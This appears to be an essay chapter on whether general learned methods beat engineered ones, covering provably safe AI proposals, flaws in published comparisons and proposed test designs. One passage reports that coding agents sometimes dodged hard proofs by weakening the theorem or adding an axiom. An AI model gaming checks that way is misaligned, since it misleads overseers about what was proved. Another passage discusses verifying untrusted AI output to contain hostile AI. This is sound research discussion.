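Some researchers want to go much further and base the safety of advanced AI on proof. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue for this in *Provably safe systems* (2023), whose subtitle calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) They want AI to automate formal verification, and they propose proving that the probability of a bad outcome stays below a set limit.

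*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a framework with three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification in that model. The verifier can check the AI's output, so nobody has to understand the network itself. According to the paper, full proofs are hard to produce even for fairly simple programs, so the framework also allows weaker guarantees, such as a proved limit on the chance of failure.

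Andrew Dickson objected that nobody can model the physical world well enough for this, because physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro replied that the fundamental laws covering everyday conditions are known, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on them. Engineers also don't need to verify every possible system, since they can design new ones to be verifiable. Omohundro expected AI to remove much of the labour, and cited forecasts that it would prove theorems at the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026.

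That forecast has come true, and the proofs for xv6 show that the labour is shrinking. But Omohundro's point about physics is weaker. Engineers predict how a reactor's coolant will behave using approximations, each checked by experiment over a limited range, rather than deriving it from the equations for the coolant's particles. If two coolant models fit every test but predict different outcomes in an accident, a verifier can produce a valid proof from either one, and at least one of those proofs will be wrong about the reactor.

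Omohundro also described a narrower goal of protecting infrastructure such as software, cryptography and computer hardware from hostile AI. An untrusted AI could submit a design together with a proof that it meets a specification, and a trusted checker would accept only valid proofs. This is much more plausible, because people can specify exactly what software may do, and proving that a program meets its specification is far easier than proving that it will never harm anything else. But it wouldn't control what an AI does outside the protected systems.

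Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, raises further objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One is that the framework only moves the difficulty, since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested requiring DNA-synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds says such a proof would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

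Another objection is about competition. Hatfield-Dodds supports AI that writes verified software, but expects explicit software to lose to machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Developers who accepted only provable parts would then fall behind those who didn't. This argument is close to the bitter lesson, but adds that a safe design protects nobody if people choose a more capable one.

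Nobody has built a general-purpose AI from provable parts, so nobody has directly measured how much performance it would lose. The CIFAR-10 results support Hatfield-Dodds for perception, where the loss is large even on small photographs. ACAS Xu and the verified compilers support Omohundro for tasks that people can specify exactly. A fair test would compare both kinds of design on the same task with the same compute, and count the engineers' time as well as the errors.

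## How comparisons of learned and engineered methods go wrong

Nobody has yet run that fair test of provable components, but researchers have compared learned and engineered methods in many other fields. Most of the evidence about the bitter lesson comes from such comparisons, many of which are unfair in ways a reader can learn to spot.

### Weak opponents

A learned method can look better than it is when it is compared with a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked how often this happens in research on the equations of fluid flow. Standard solvers for these equations divide space into cells, as physics-based weather models do, and smaller cells give a more accurate answer but take longer. Of 76 articles that claimed a learned method had beaten a standard solver, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

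McGreivy and Hakim propose two rules, that researchers compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and that they use an efficient solver for the problem. The first rule is easy to break by accident, because researchers often generate training data with a slow, highly accurate solver and then time their less accurate network against it. This comparison is unfair because the solver would also run orders of magnitude faster with larger cells, at lower accuracy.

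McGreivy and Hakim also re-ran ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, and the solver won seven. One network's advantage fell from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 7, and another network went from 24 times faster to 10 times slower. But McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose problems in one or two dimensions with simple shapes, which probably suit standard solvers, so the solver might win less often on other problems.

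Unfavourable results also tend to go unreported. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 articles with 60 on physics-informed neural networks, a technique that researchers know to be slower than standard solvers. Speed or computing requirements relative to a standard solver were mentioned in 80% of abstracts in the first group and 8% in the second.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, applied similar rules to a different field. Topology optimization decides where to put material so that, for example, a structure is as stiff as possible. They re-tested a learned design generator called Optimize Any Topology one step at a time:

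| Comparison, on a 256 × 256 grid | Learned method's speed-up |
|---|---|
| Published times | 134 |
| Both released programs on the same computer | 78.6 |
| Efficient version of the classical program | 18.6 |
| The same, timed only until its design was as good | 3.5 |

The last figure ranged from 1.5 to 3.5, depending on the test problems and the definition of "as good". Yang and Wang also found the stopping point with hindsight, which favours the classical program. A second learned method took 2 to 6.5 times as long as an efficient classical program to reach the same quality. But a third remained about 16,000 times faster than the classical code used in its own article, although a better classical algorithm might narrow that gap.

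Language models can now build stronger baselines. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 36 prediction tasks from deep-learning studies in leading scientific journals and had Claude Opus 5 write a reasonable baseline for each. The baselines achieved a median of 95.5% of the published model's improvement over a trivial guess, and matched or beat the published model on 12 tasks. Most of the baselines were also learned, and more than half used boosted trees. The results therefore show that many published models were compared with weak baselines, but not that engineered methods would have beaten them.

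Weak opponents can also flatter built-in knowledge, as the basic unconstrained network did in the molecular experiments.

### Unequal tuning

Most learning methods have settings that people choose before training, such as the size of a network or the depth of a tree. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the accuracy of a random setting follows the same bell curve for both. The best of 200 settings will be about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.5 for the best of 10, so the method tested with more settings will usually appear better.

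This makes the long argument over boosted trees and neural networks hard to judge. One study tried up to 30 settings per method, another 400 and another 1,000. All three chose among the settings using a single held-out part of the data, which on a small table can favour a lucky setting. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set out to give every method its best chance:

1. They examined 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks on tables.
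2. They tried a default setting and the same number of random settings, 200, for nearly every method that has settings to tune.
3. They judged each setting by training the method eight times, holding out a different eighth of the training data each time.
4. They then also tested a weighted average of the predictions from several settings.

The boosted-tree program CatBoost ranked first when Erickson and colleagues used ordinary tuning, but a neural network called TabM ranked first when they averaged several models. The three methods that led the final ranking, two networks and another boosted-tree program, would all have ranked below CatBoost without averaging. Using a single held-out part of the data instead of eight underestimated every method's performance and shifted the ranking towards methods that already average several models internally.

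The change at the top of the ranking mildly supports the bitter lesson, because averaging needs more compute but no knowledge of what the tables describe. Pretrained models such as *TabPFN-3* have since taken the lead. But trying the same number of settings for each method doesn't equalize compute. TabM ran on a GPU and CatBoost on CPUs, and averaging makes every later prediction slower. Several of the benchmark's designers had also developed methods that it ranks. The designers published the stored predictions, so others can repeat the analysis with different rules.

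### Test cases in the training data

A test measures how well a model handles new cases only if the cases are new. In drug design, researchers train networks on a database called PDBbind to predict how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein, then usually test them on a collection called CASF. *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (Graber, Stockinger and colleagues, 2025) found that 49% of the test cases had a close match in the training data, with a similar protein, a similar molecule in a similar position and a similar binding strength.

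To see how much similarity to the training data helps, Graber and colleagues wrote a program that predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein by finding the five most similar training cases and averaging their answers. Its predictions correlated at 0.72 with the measured values, which is competitive with some published deep networks. A version that compared only the small molecules and ignored the proteins reached 0.71, even though binding depends on both.

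They then removed the near-twins and many near-duplicates within the training data, which shrank it by about 12% in all. The performance of Pafnucy, a network that had the lowest error of any model on the full test, fell almost to the level of the lookup program. Another network, GenScore, lost much less. Having 12% less data would hardly explain Pafnucy's fall. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), a method from 2020 came second on the cleaned data, while supposedly better ones from 2023 and 2024 did significantly worse.

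Leakage favours learned methods over engineered ones, because a hand-written formula with a few adjustable parameters can't memorise thousands of examples. It can also distort error curves, since a larger network can memorise more and so may seem to benefit from scale. The remedy is to keep similar cases together when dividing data into training and test sets, instead of dividing it at random, and to report how well a simple lookup of the training data does.

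### Wrong reference answers

The answers used for marking can be wrong too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, though several of those answers seemed wrong at first. The experts who had supplied those problems rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. After they corrected the errors, Astra's answer was right in every such case.

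Older tests have the same problem. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review apparent failures on six benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, only 4 of the 152 apparent failures were real mistakes by the model. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6·P/18, which is the same quantity.

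Reviewers checked only the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and removed the faulty ones, leaving 116 of the original 202. This raised the model's score from 47% to 79%, but its average number of right answers barely changed, from about 95 to 91. Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but reviewers should also check some of the answers marked right, since these may match a wrong reference answer.

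Wrong references can hide large differences between methods. If a share e of the references is wrong, and a method's true error rate is m, its measured error rate is about

m + e − m·e

Wrong reference answers can hide a large difference between two methods. Suppose 10% of the reference answers are wrong, the methods' errors are independent of the reference errors, and a wrong answer never matches a wrong reference. A method that is wrong 1% of the time then seems to be wrong 10.9% of the time, and one that is wrong 10% of the time seems to be wrong 19% of the time, so a tenfold difference looks less than twofold. On an error curve, the wrong references would look like a minimum error rate that neither method can get below. Such a test is useless for choosing between a system that fails once in a thousand cases and one that fails once in a million.

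### Costs that nobody counted

A trained network can be very fast to run, but someone has to pay for the data and the training first. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, calculate how many problems a learned solver must answer before it saves anything:

N* = (N_tr·c_gen + C_train)/(c_cl − c_nn)

N_tr is the number of training examples, c_gen is the compute needed to generate each one, and C_train is the compute needed for training. A single solution takes c_cl of compute with the standard solver and c_nn with the network.

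In one well-known article, the network took 0.005 seconds per solution and the standard solver took 2.2 seconds, a 440-fold speed-up. But preparing the data and training the network took about 12 hours, so the network had to solve about 20,000 problems before it saved any time. The application required 30,000 solutions. The whole job took about 12 hours with the network and a little over 18 with the solver, so the overall speed-up was about 1.5-fold.

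Huang and colleagues also measured the break-even point for flow through a porous material. No network with an error below 1% reached it before about 31,000 solutions, even though the networks ran on a GPU and the standard solver on a single processor core.

Expert time is harder to count because articles rarely report it. In an invented example, a company can choose between an engineered and a learned method with the same error rate, and an expert costs $100 an hour:

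| | Engineered | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Data and compute | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| Hours to build | 600 | 100 |
| Hours to verify | 50 | 300 |
| Total without expert time | $5,000 | $40,000 |
| Total with building time | $65,000 | $50,000 |
| Total with building and verification time | $70,000 | $80,000 |

The engineered method looks far cheaper if the company ignores the time it takes to build. Once that time is counted, the learned method is cheaper if an hour costs more than $70. If the company must also prove to a regulator that the system is safe, the learned method is cheaper only if an hour costs more than $140. The cheaper method can therefore differ between error-intolerant and forgiving domains, even if both methods perform exactly the same in each.

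AI is also changing the price of expert work. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a typical physics problem in their collection would take a world expert about a day or less, and Astra solved the problems for under $3 each on average. If agents took over 90% of the building hours in the example at negligible cost, the engineered method would cost $16,000 and the learned one $71,000. Cheaper compute can therefore favour engineered methods by making them cheaper to write. But the physics problems were precisely stated and had answers a program could check, which is not true of all engineering work.

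A comparison of how well each approach has used people's effort also has to count past work. Standard solvers build on decades of research, and learned weather models rely on records that took decades to collect. A company that only needs to choose a method today can ignore that work.

### One point instead of a curve

Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, compared neural networks with standard solvers over a range of accuracies on three problems: flow through porous ground, a fluid flow that changes over time, and air pressure on the surface of a car. They left out the resources needed to obtain data and train the networks, which favours the networks. On all three, the networks could be much faster at low to moderate accuracy, and the standard solvers were better at high accuracy. A comparison at only one level of accuracy could have favoured either method, depending on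 the level chosen.

A win at one budget can't test premise 3, that built-in knowledge gives only a head start, because measuring a rate of improvement takes at least two points. Suppose that at 100 units of compute, an engineered method has an error of 8% and a general method has 10%. If their scaling exponents are 0.1 and 0.3, respectively, the general method will overtake at about 305 units. If the exponents are swapped, the engineered method's relative lead will keep growing, even though the errors at 100 units are the same.

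Two budgets are enough to estimate the exponents, but not always well enough. If each measured error has an uncertainty of 5%, the gap between the two exponents has an uncertainty of about

0.1/ln(C₂/C₁)

where C₁ and C₂ are the smaller and larger budgets. That is 0.04 for budgets that differ tenfold and 0.014 for budgets that differ a thousandfold. Crossover forecasts are so sensitive to this gap that a tenfold range would give only a rough one.

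A single benchmark can mislead in the same way. Huang and colleagues compared published results for two network designs, the Fourier neural operator and U-Net. The Fourier neural operator did better on all 11 tasks in one benchmark, 43% of tasks in another and 20% in a third. The choice of score can also reverse a ranking, as it did for forecasts of record heat.

### What to check in a published comparison

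1. Is the opponent the most efficient method available, and did the researchers compare the two at equal accuracy on comparable hardware?
2. Did both methods get the same tuning budget and the same procedure for choosing settings?
3. How well does a simple lookup of similar training examples do on the test?
4. Who checked the reference answers, and did they look at answers marked right as well as those marked wrong?
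5. Do the costs include data, training, expert time and verification, and how many uses would repay them?
6. How wide a range of compute or data do the results cover?
7. Would the researchers have published the opposite result?

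## Experiments that could decide the question

Researchers can avoid most of the faults of past comparisons by publishing an experiment's rules before running it. The rules should specify the competing methods, the measure of success, the range of compute and the results that would count against the bitter lesson.

### Hypotheses that can fail

A reasonable horizon is a thousandfold rise in compute, which takes about 17 years on a fixed budget at recent prices. Nobody has to wait that long, because researchers can start from a small budget and buy the whole rise now. The bitter lesson then predicts that, by the end of the rise:

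1. With 10,000 training examples, a general method has a lower error than any method that people have built domain knowledge into.
2. Where one failure costs as much as 10,000 refusals, a general method has the lowest expected cost per case.
3. Where only a proof counts, a general method proves more new programs correct than any rival with the same budget.

Unless an experiment has a fixed end date, either side can declare victory while it is ahead. Xu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions*, tested provers on 600 logical statements that come up in verifying software, including parts of Linux. A combination of engineered provers proved 22% of them, while the best language model proved about 2% on its first attempt. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, report that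 nine months later general coding agents proved up to 85% of the first 300 statements. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because the agents had newer models, tools and many attempts, but anyone who had declared engineered provers the winner in January would have looked wrong by October.

### Four competitors

Each experiment would compare four methods, or arms:

| Arm | Forces in molecules | Chess endgames | New verified programs |
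|---|---|---|---|
| General | Plain transformer | Self-taught network with search | Coding agent with only a proof checker |
| Engineered by people | Hand-written formula | Hand-written evaluation with search | Experts with automated provers |
| Hybrid | Network with rotational symmetry built in | Self-taught network with hand-written rules for refusing | Coding agent with automated provers and a hand-designed plan |
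| Engineered by AI | Formula written by a coding agent | Program written by a coding agent | Automated prover written by a coding agent |

The test should include the AI-engineered arm because models sometimes do better by writing a conventional program than by doing the task themselves. In *ReaComp* (2026), coding agents studied examples of a language model's reasoning and wrote solvers for problems whose solution is a program in a restricted language. On the harder problems, a group of these solvers got 84.7% right without calling a language model, which was 16.3 percentage points more than language models achieved with extra compute on each problem.

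The compute counted for each arm has to include building, tuning and running its method. Engineered methods can also use more compute, for example to fit a formula's constants or to search further ahead in chess.

### Making data scarce on purpose

Forces in molecules suit the first experiment because more than 100 million examples exist and all four arms are possible. Researchers would give each arm 100, 10,000 or 1,000,000 molecules and test it at five levels of compute, from a tenth of the starting amount to 1,000 times the starting amount. This makes 60 combinations. Each combination with 100 molecules would need perhaps 20 different samples, since one lucky sample could decide the result.

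The million-molecule condition is a control. If the general arm loses even there, scarce data isn't the reason. If it wins with a million molecules and loses with 10,000, the lesson stops holding somewhere in between, and further experiments can narrow down where.

Bryant and Liu came closest to this design when they trained networks on 10 to 60,000 images of handwritten digits at many levels of compute. But they used only one type of network in each domain and did not compare it with an engineered system. They also stopped each run at its best result on held-out examples, and someone who really has only ten examples can't spare any to hold out.

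The floor depends on the training recipe, so a badly tuned arm could seem to stop improving too early. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a fixed 100 million tokens. With an older recipe, the loss fell to 3.35 at about 10¹⁹ operations and then rose as compute increased. With a better recipe, the loss was below 3.20 at ten times that compute.

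Tuning can also erase one method's lead. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary language models with ones that learn by filling in masked words. With the usual weight decay, the masked-word model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the two were about level, with the masked-word model at 3.48 and the ordinary model at 3.42. Each team therefore has to retune its method for every combination of data and compute, using only the molecules in that combination.

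Even good measurements may not reveal whether a curve has a floor. Take two invented error curves:

0.5·C^(−0.15) and 0.05 + 0.48·C^(−0.2)

The two curves never differ by more than about 6% between C = 1 and C = 10,000, so ordinary measurement error could hide the difference, even though one falls towards zero and the other can't go below 0.05. Their exponents differ, so misjudging the floor also distorts the estimated exponent. Kim and colleagues propose comparing methods by where their fitted curves level off under unlimited compute. That is a useful summary, and researchers should report both exponents and floors, but they should base the verdict on errors measured at the horizon.

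### Counting every failure

Chess endgames suit the second experiment because tablebases list the result of perfect play from every position with up to six pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) counts a move as a blunder if it worsens that result, so a move that gives up a win is an error even if the opponent doesn't notice. Researchers would draw positions at random from recorded games, and each arm would play a move or refuse. No arm could consult the tablebases, and a memory limit would keep each arm from storing them.

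A chess experiment can simulate intolerable errors by penalizing failures heavily. If the penalty is 1 for a refusal and 10,000 for a failure, an arm that refuses every position has an average penalty of 1 per position. An arm that never refuses is therefore worth using only if it fails less than once in 10,000 positions. Self-play also provides unlimited practice, so scarce data can't explain a poor result.

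The closest existing study is *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026). A language model wrote every parameter of ten game-playing networks, without training them. Garrido Merchán compared six of them with perfect play in every reachable position, up to 104,399 positions for one game, so those results have no sampling error. The two chess endgame networks found an immediate winning tactic 84.9% and 100% of the time, but succeeded only 0.57% and 9.13% of the time in full play. A program that used the same hand-set evaluation and looked two moves ahead beat the networks in every game, so an AI-engineered arm of an experiment should be free to use search. The study included no trained network, so it can't show whether learning would have done better.

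### How many trials a comparison takes

To compare two failure rates p₁ and p₂, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)²·[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

trials. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, this is

n = 7.84 × 0.00015/0.00005² ≈ 470,000

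With that many trials, the worse arm would fail about 47 times and the better one about 24. Telling two small rates apart takes about the same number of failures at any level, as long as one is twice the other, so the number of trials grows as the rates shrink:

| Failure rates | Trials per arm | One computer, 1,000 trials a second | 1,000 test rigs, one trial an hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 | 4,700 | 5 seconds | 5 hours |
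| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | 470,000 | 8 minutes | 20 days |
| 1 in a million and 1 in 2 million | 47 million | 13 hours | 5 years |
| 1 in a billion and 1 in 2 billion | 47 billion | 18 months | 5,400 years |

A thousand computers could finish 47 billion trials of a purely software task in 13 hours, but running that many trials on physical equipment is infeasible.

### What rare-event simulation can recover

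Subset simulation breaks a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. To estimate how often two simulated aircraft collide, engineers could run 1,000 encounters and keep the 100 in which the aircraft came closest. They would then generate 1,000 new encounters similar to those, keep the closest 100, and repeat. If the aircraft collide in just the closest 100 encounters of the ninth round, the estimated probability is (1/10)⁹, or one in a billion, after 9,000 simulations.

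This requires a measure of how close each trial came to failure. Distance works for aircraft, but a chess move that is nearly a blunder may look no different from a good one. *SCARCE* (2026) notes that designing such a measure takes detailed knowledge of how the failures are arranged, and tries to learn the measure from data instead.

Importance sampling means testing dangerous cases more often than they occur and giving each one less weight to compensate. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million cases, and engineers choose tests so that it occurs once in ten. Each failure then has a weight of 1/100,000. If 1,000 tests produce 100 failures, the estimated rate is (100 × 1/100,000) ÷ 1,000, or one in a million, which matches the true rate.

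But suppose the system also fails in another way, nine times in a million, and the chosen tests never include those cases. The true rate is then ten in a million, but the estimate is still one in a million and looks just as precise. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) constructs an example with three separate failure regions, one of which such methods can easily miss.

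In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often language models give harmful answers. By sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of each model, they could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per question, but that would be far too few to check a rate of one in a billion. More sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after about 1,000 samples per question.

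Another option is to extrapolate from more common failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That accuracy may be enough for a warning, but not to distinguish between two experimental arms whose failure rates differ by a factor of two.

These methods work best for failures that engineers already know how to approach. A learned system may fail in ways nobody has anticipated, so rare-event estimates could miss more of its failures and be biased in its favour. The endgame experiment could measure this bias at failure rates of around one in a million by comparing each estimate with a full count.

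### Repeated tests and planted faults

When a system fails a test, engineers usually fix the fault and test again. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, asked how long the next test should be. Their example was a reactor protection system that may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence requires 4,603 demands without a failure. If engineers repeat the same test after every failure, even a system that never improves will eventually pass.

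This loophole matters more for learned systems, because developers with enough compute can easily train many versions. A network that fails once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing the test. If a developer trains 100 such networks and tests each one separately, the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

Littlewood and Wright recommend a stricter rule, based on how likely the system is to handle its next m demands without failing. After N demands with j failures, and with no other information, that probability is about

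(N/(N + m))^(j+1)

After 4,602 demands without a failure, the system has a 99% chance of handling all of the next 46. If it fails once, it needs 9,229 demands in total to reach 99% again. Even if the failure came on the last demand of the first test, that means 4,627 more demands.

A stopping rule can count a failure as evidence against the system, but this one assumes that the repair doesn't make the system worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for reusing evidence gathered before a software change, some of which assume that the change improved the software. There is little reason to assume this when the change is retraining a network. Each team in the endgame experiment should therefore finish its arm before the test and make no repairs during it.

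Planted faults can show how well a test finds mistakes, but not how often the system will fail. If engineers plant 100 faults and a test finds 80 of them, along with 8 real ones, there may be about 10 real faults in total. This estimate holds only if the real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones. Littlewood and Wright cite evidence that software faults differ by several orders of magnitude in how much they contribute to failure, so the two the test missed may be very hard to find. In a neural network, a planted mistake may look nothing like the ones the network learned.

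### New programs and hidden checks

The third experiment needs new specifications, because models may have seen answers to published ones. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems about 1,007 existing programs for $1,792. At $100 an hour, that would buy about 49 seconds of an expert's time per theorem. No Lean proofs of these theorems existed, but people had published proofs in another system, which could have given the model hints. The test also didn't compare the model with an engineered system.

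The same sample-size formula gives about 385 specifications per arm for telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one, so all four arms would receive the same 400 specifications. They would also have the same total budget, which would cover failed attempts, expert time and the work of building the arm. Researchers would repeat the test at budgets from $1 to $1,000 per specification. At each budget, the arm with the most proved programs would also have the most per dollar.

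If the budget varied between arms, an arm that solved the easy tasks and gave up on the rest would look efficient. Yao and colleagues noticed a similar problem with coding agents, which sometimes avoided a difficult proof by weakening the theorem or adding an axiom, so they compared costs only on tasks that both methods had solved. Giving every arm the same fixed budget keeps the hard tasks in the comparison, provided a separate program rejects any proof that changes the theorem or adds an axiom.

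Their system is a hybrid in which language models follow a hand-designed plan for dividing up proofs and sharing intermediate results. It completed up to 26 of Vero's 43 collections of code, while standard coding agents with the same models completed at most three. But the ordinary GPT-5.5 agent in Vero's own tests completed 27 at very high reasoning effort, so the plan's advantage may disappear with a larger budget.

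Experts who build none of the experiment's arms should write the specifications, and the researchers should also check them. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used coding agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming tasks, and found arguably wrong reference specifications for 80 of them. The people who built the benchmark accepted every finding. For each new specification, the experts would prepare a hidden set of correct and incorrect outputs. A proof would count only if the specification accepted the correct outputs and rejected the incorrect ones, and the program passed hidden tests.

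*DafnyCert* (2026) calls a specification weak if two programs can both satisfy it and give different outputs for the same valid input. Researchers could also check for this weakness by running the proved programs from all four arms on the same inputs and asking an expert about any disagreement. Some differences are harmless, such as when programs return two equally short routes, while others reveal a missing requirement. Agreement is less conclusive, because the same gap in the specification might affect all four programs.

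Writing specifications needs a separate test, because if the arms wrote their own specifications, one could get more proofs by writing weaker ones. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), models had to write specifications for repairs to real software, and only 46% to 61% of those specifications passed a full audit, depending on the verification tool. Their main weakness was that they covered too few of the relevant functions.

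### What each result would mean

Each experiment needs one main comparison, between the general arm and the better of the two arms with built-in human knowledge of how to do the task. Comparing every pair of the four arms would take six tests. If the arms were equally good and the tests independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 26%.

| Experiment | For the lesson | Against it | For neither |
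|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 molecules | The general arm's error is at least 10% lower at the horizon | The general arm's error is at least 10% higher, and it hasn't been catching up over the last hundredfold rise | A smaller gap, or a rival's lead that is still shrinking |
| Chess endgames | The general arm has a clearly lower cost per position | A rival has a clearly lower cost, and the general arm isn't catching up | A gap that chance could explain, or a rival's lead that is still shrinking |
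| New programs | The general arm proves clearly more programs at the largest budget | A rival proves clearly more, and its lead isn't shrinking | A gap that chance could explain, or a rival's lead that is still shrinking |

In the last two experiments, "clearly" means the difference passes the 5% test. A shrinking lead counts for neither side because the general arm may overtake just after the horizon. Supporters of the general arm could propose a new test with a longer horizon, but they couldn't count the old one as a win.

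If the arm engineered by AI beats both arms that contain hand-built knowledge, that supports the claim that people shouldn't build in knowledge of how to solve a problem. If it also beats the general arm, that counts against the idea that the best finished product is a trained network. If it succeeds only with a detailed plan from a person, researchers should treat it as a hybrid.

### Is scarcity in a laboratory real?

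A random sample of 10,000 molecules resembles the larger collection it came from, but scarce data in practice often leaves out the cases that matter. Researchers could imitate such gaps by withholding every strongly stretched molecule from training and then testing the arms on those molecules. They could also take all 10,000 training examples from a few chemical families and test on others.

Network designs and training settings come from years of work with plentiful data. Someone training the first model for a new kind of reactor has no such experience. The hand-written formulas also benefit from decades of chemistry, so the task is easier in the laboratory for every arm of the experiment.

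Learning works especially well with random samples because the test cases resemble the training examples. If the general arm loses even with a random sample, real scarcity is unlikely to reverse the result. But a win may not carry over to a domain where the important cases are missing from the training data.

### Who builds the engineered arm?

The general arm could win easily because the engineering team was weak. One remedy is to have several teams build each arm with the same budget, and to recruit people who expect their own arm to win. Every arm needs the same number of teams, just as every method needs the same tuning budget. If results vary more between teams on the same arm than between arms, the experiment has mostly measured differences between teams.

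Researchers can measure the spread in results more cheaply in the experimental arm where AI does the engineering, because they can run the coding agent 100 times. They can't do the same with people, and the best engineers in a field may be too busy to take part.

Even an excellent team can use only what people know at the time. A year later, a better theory of molecular forces could improve the hand-written formula, and a new type of network could improve the general arm. Repeating the experiment every few years with the same hidden test cases would show which arm benefits more from new ideas.
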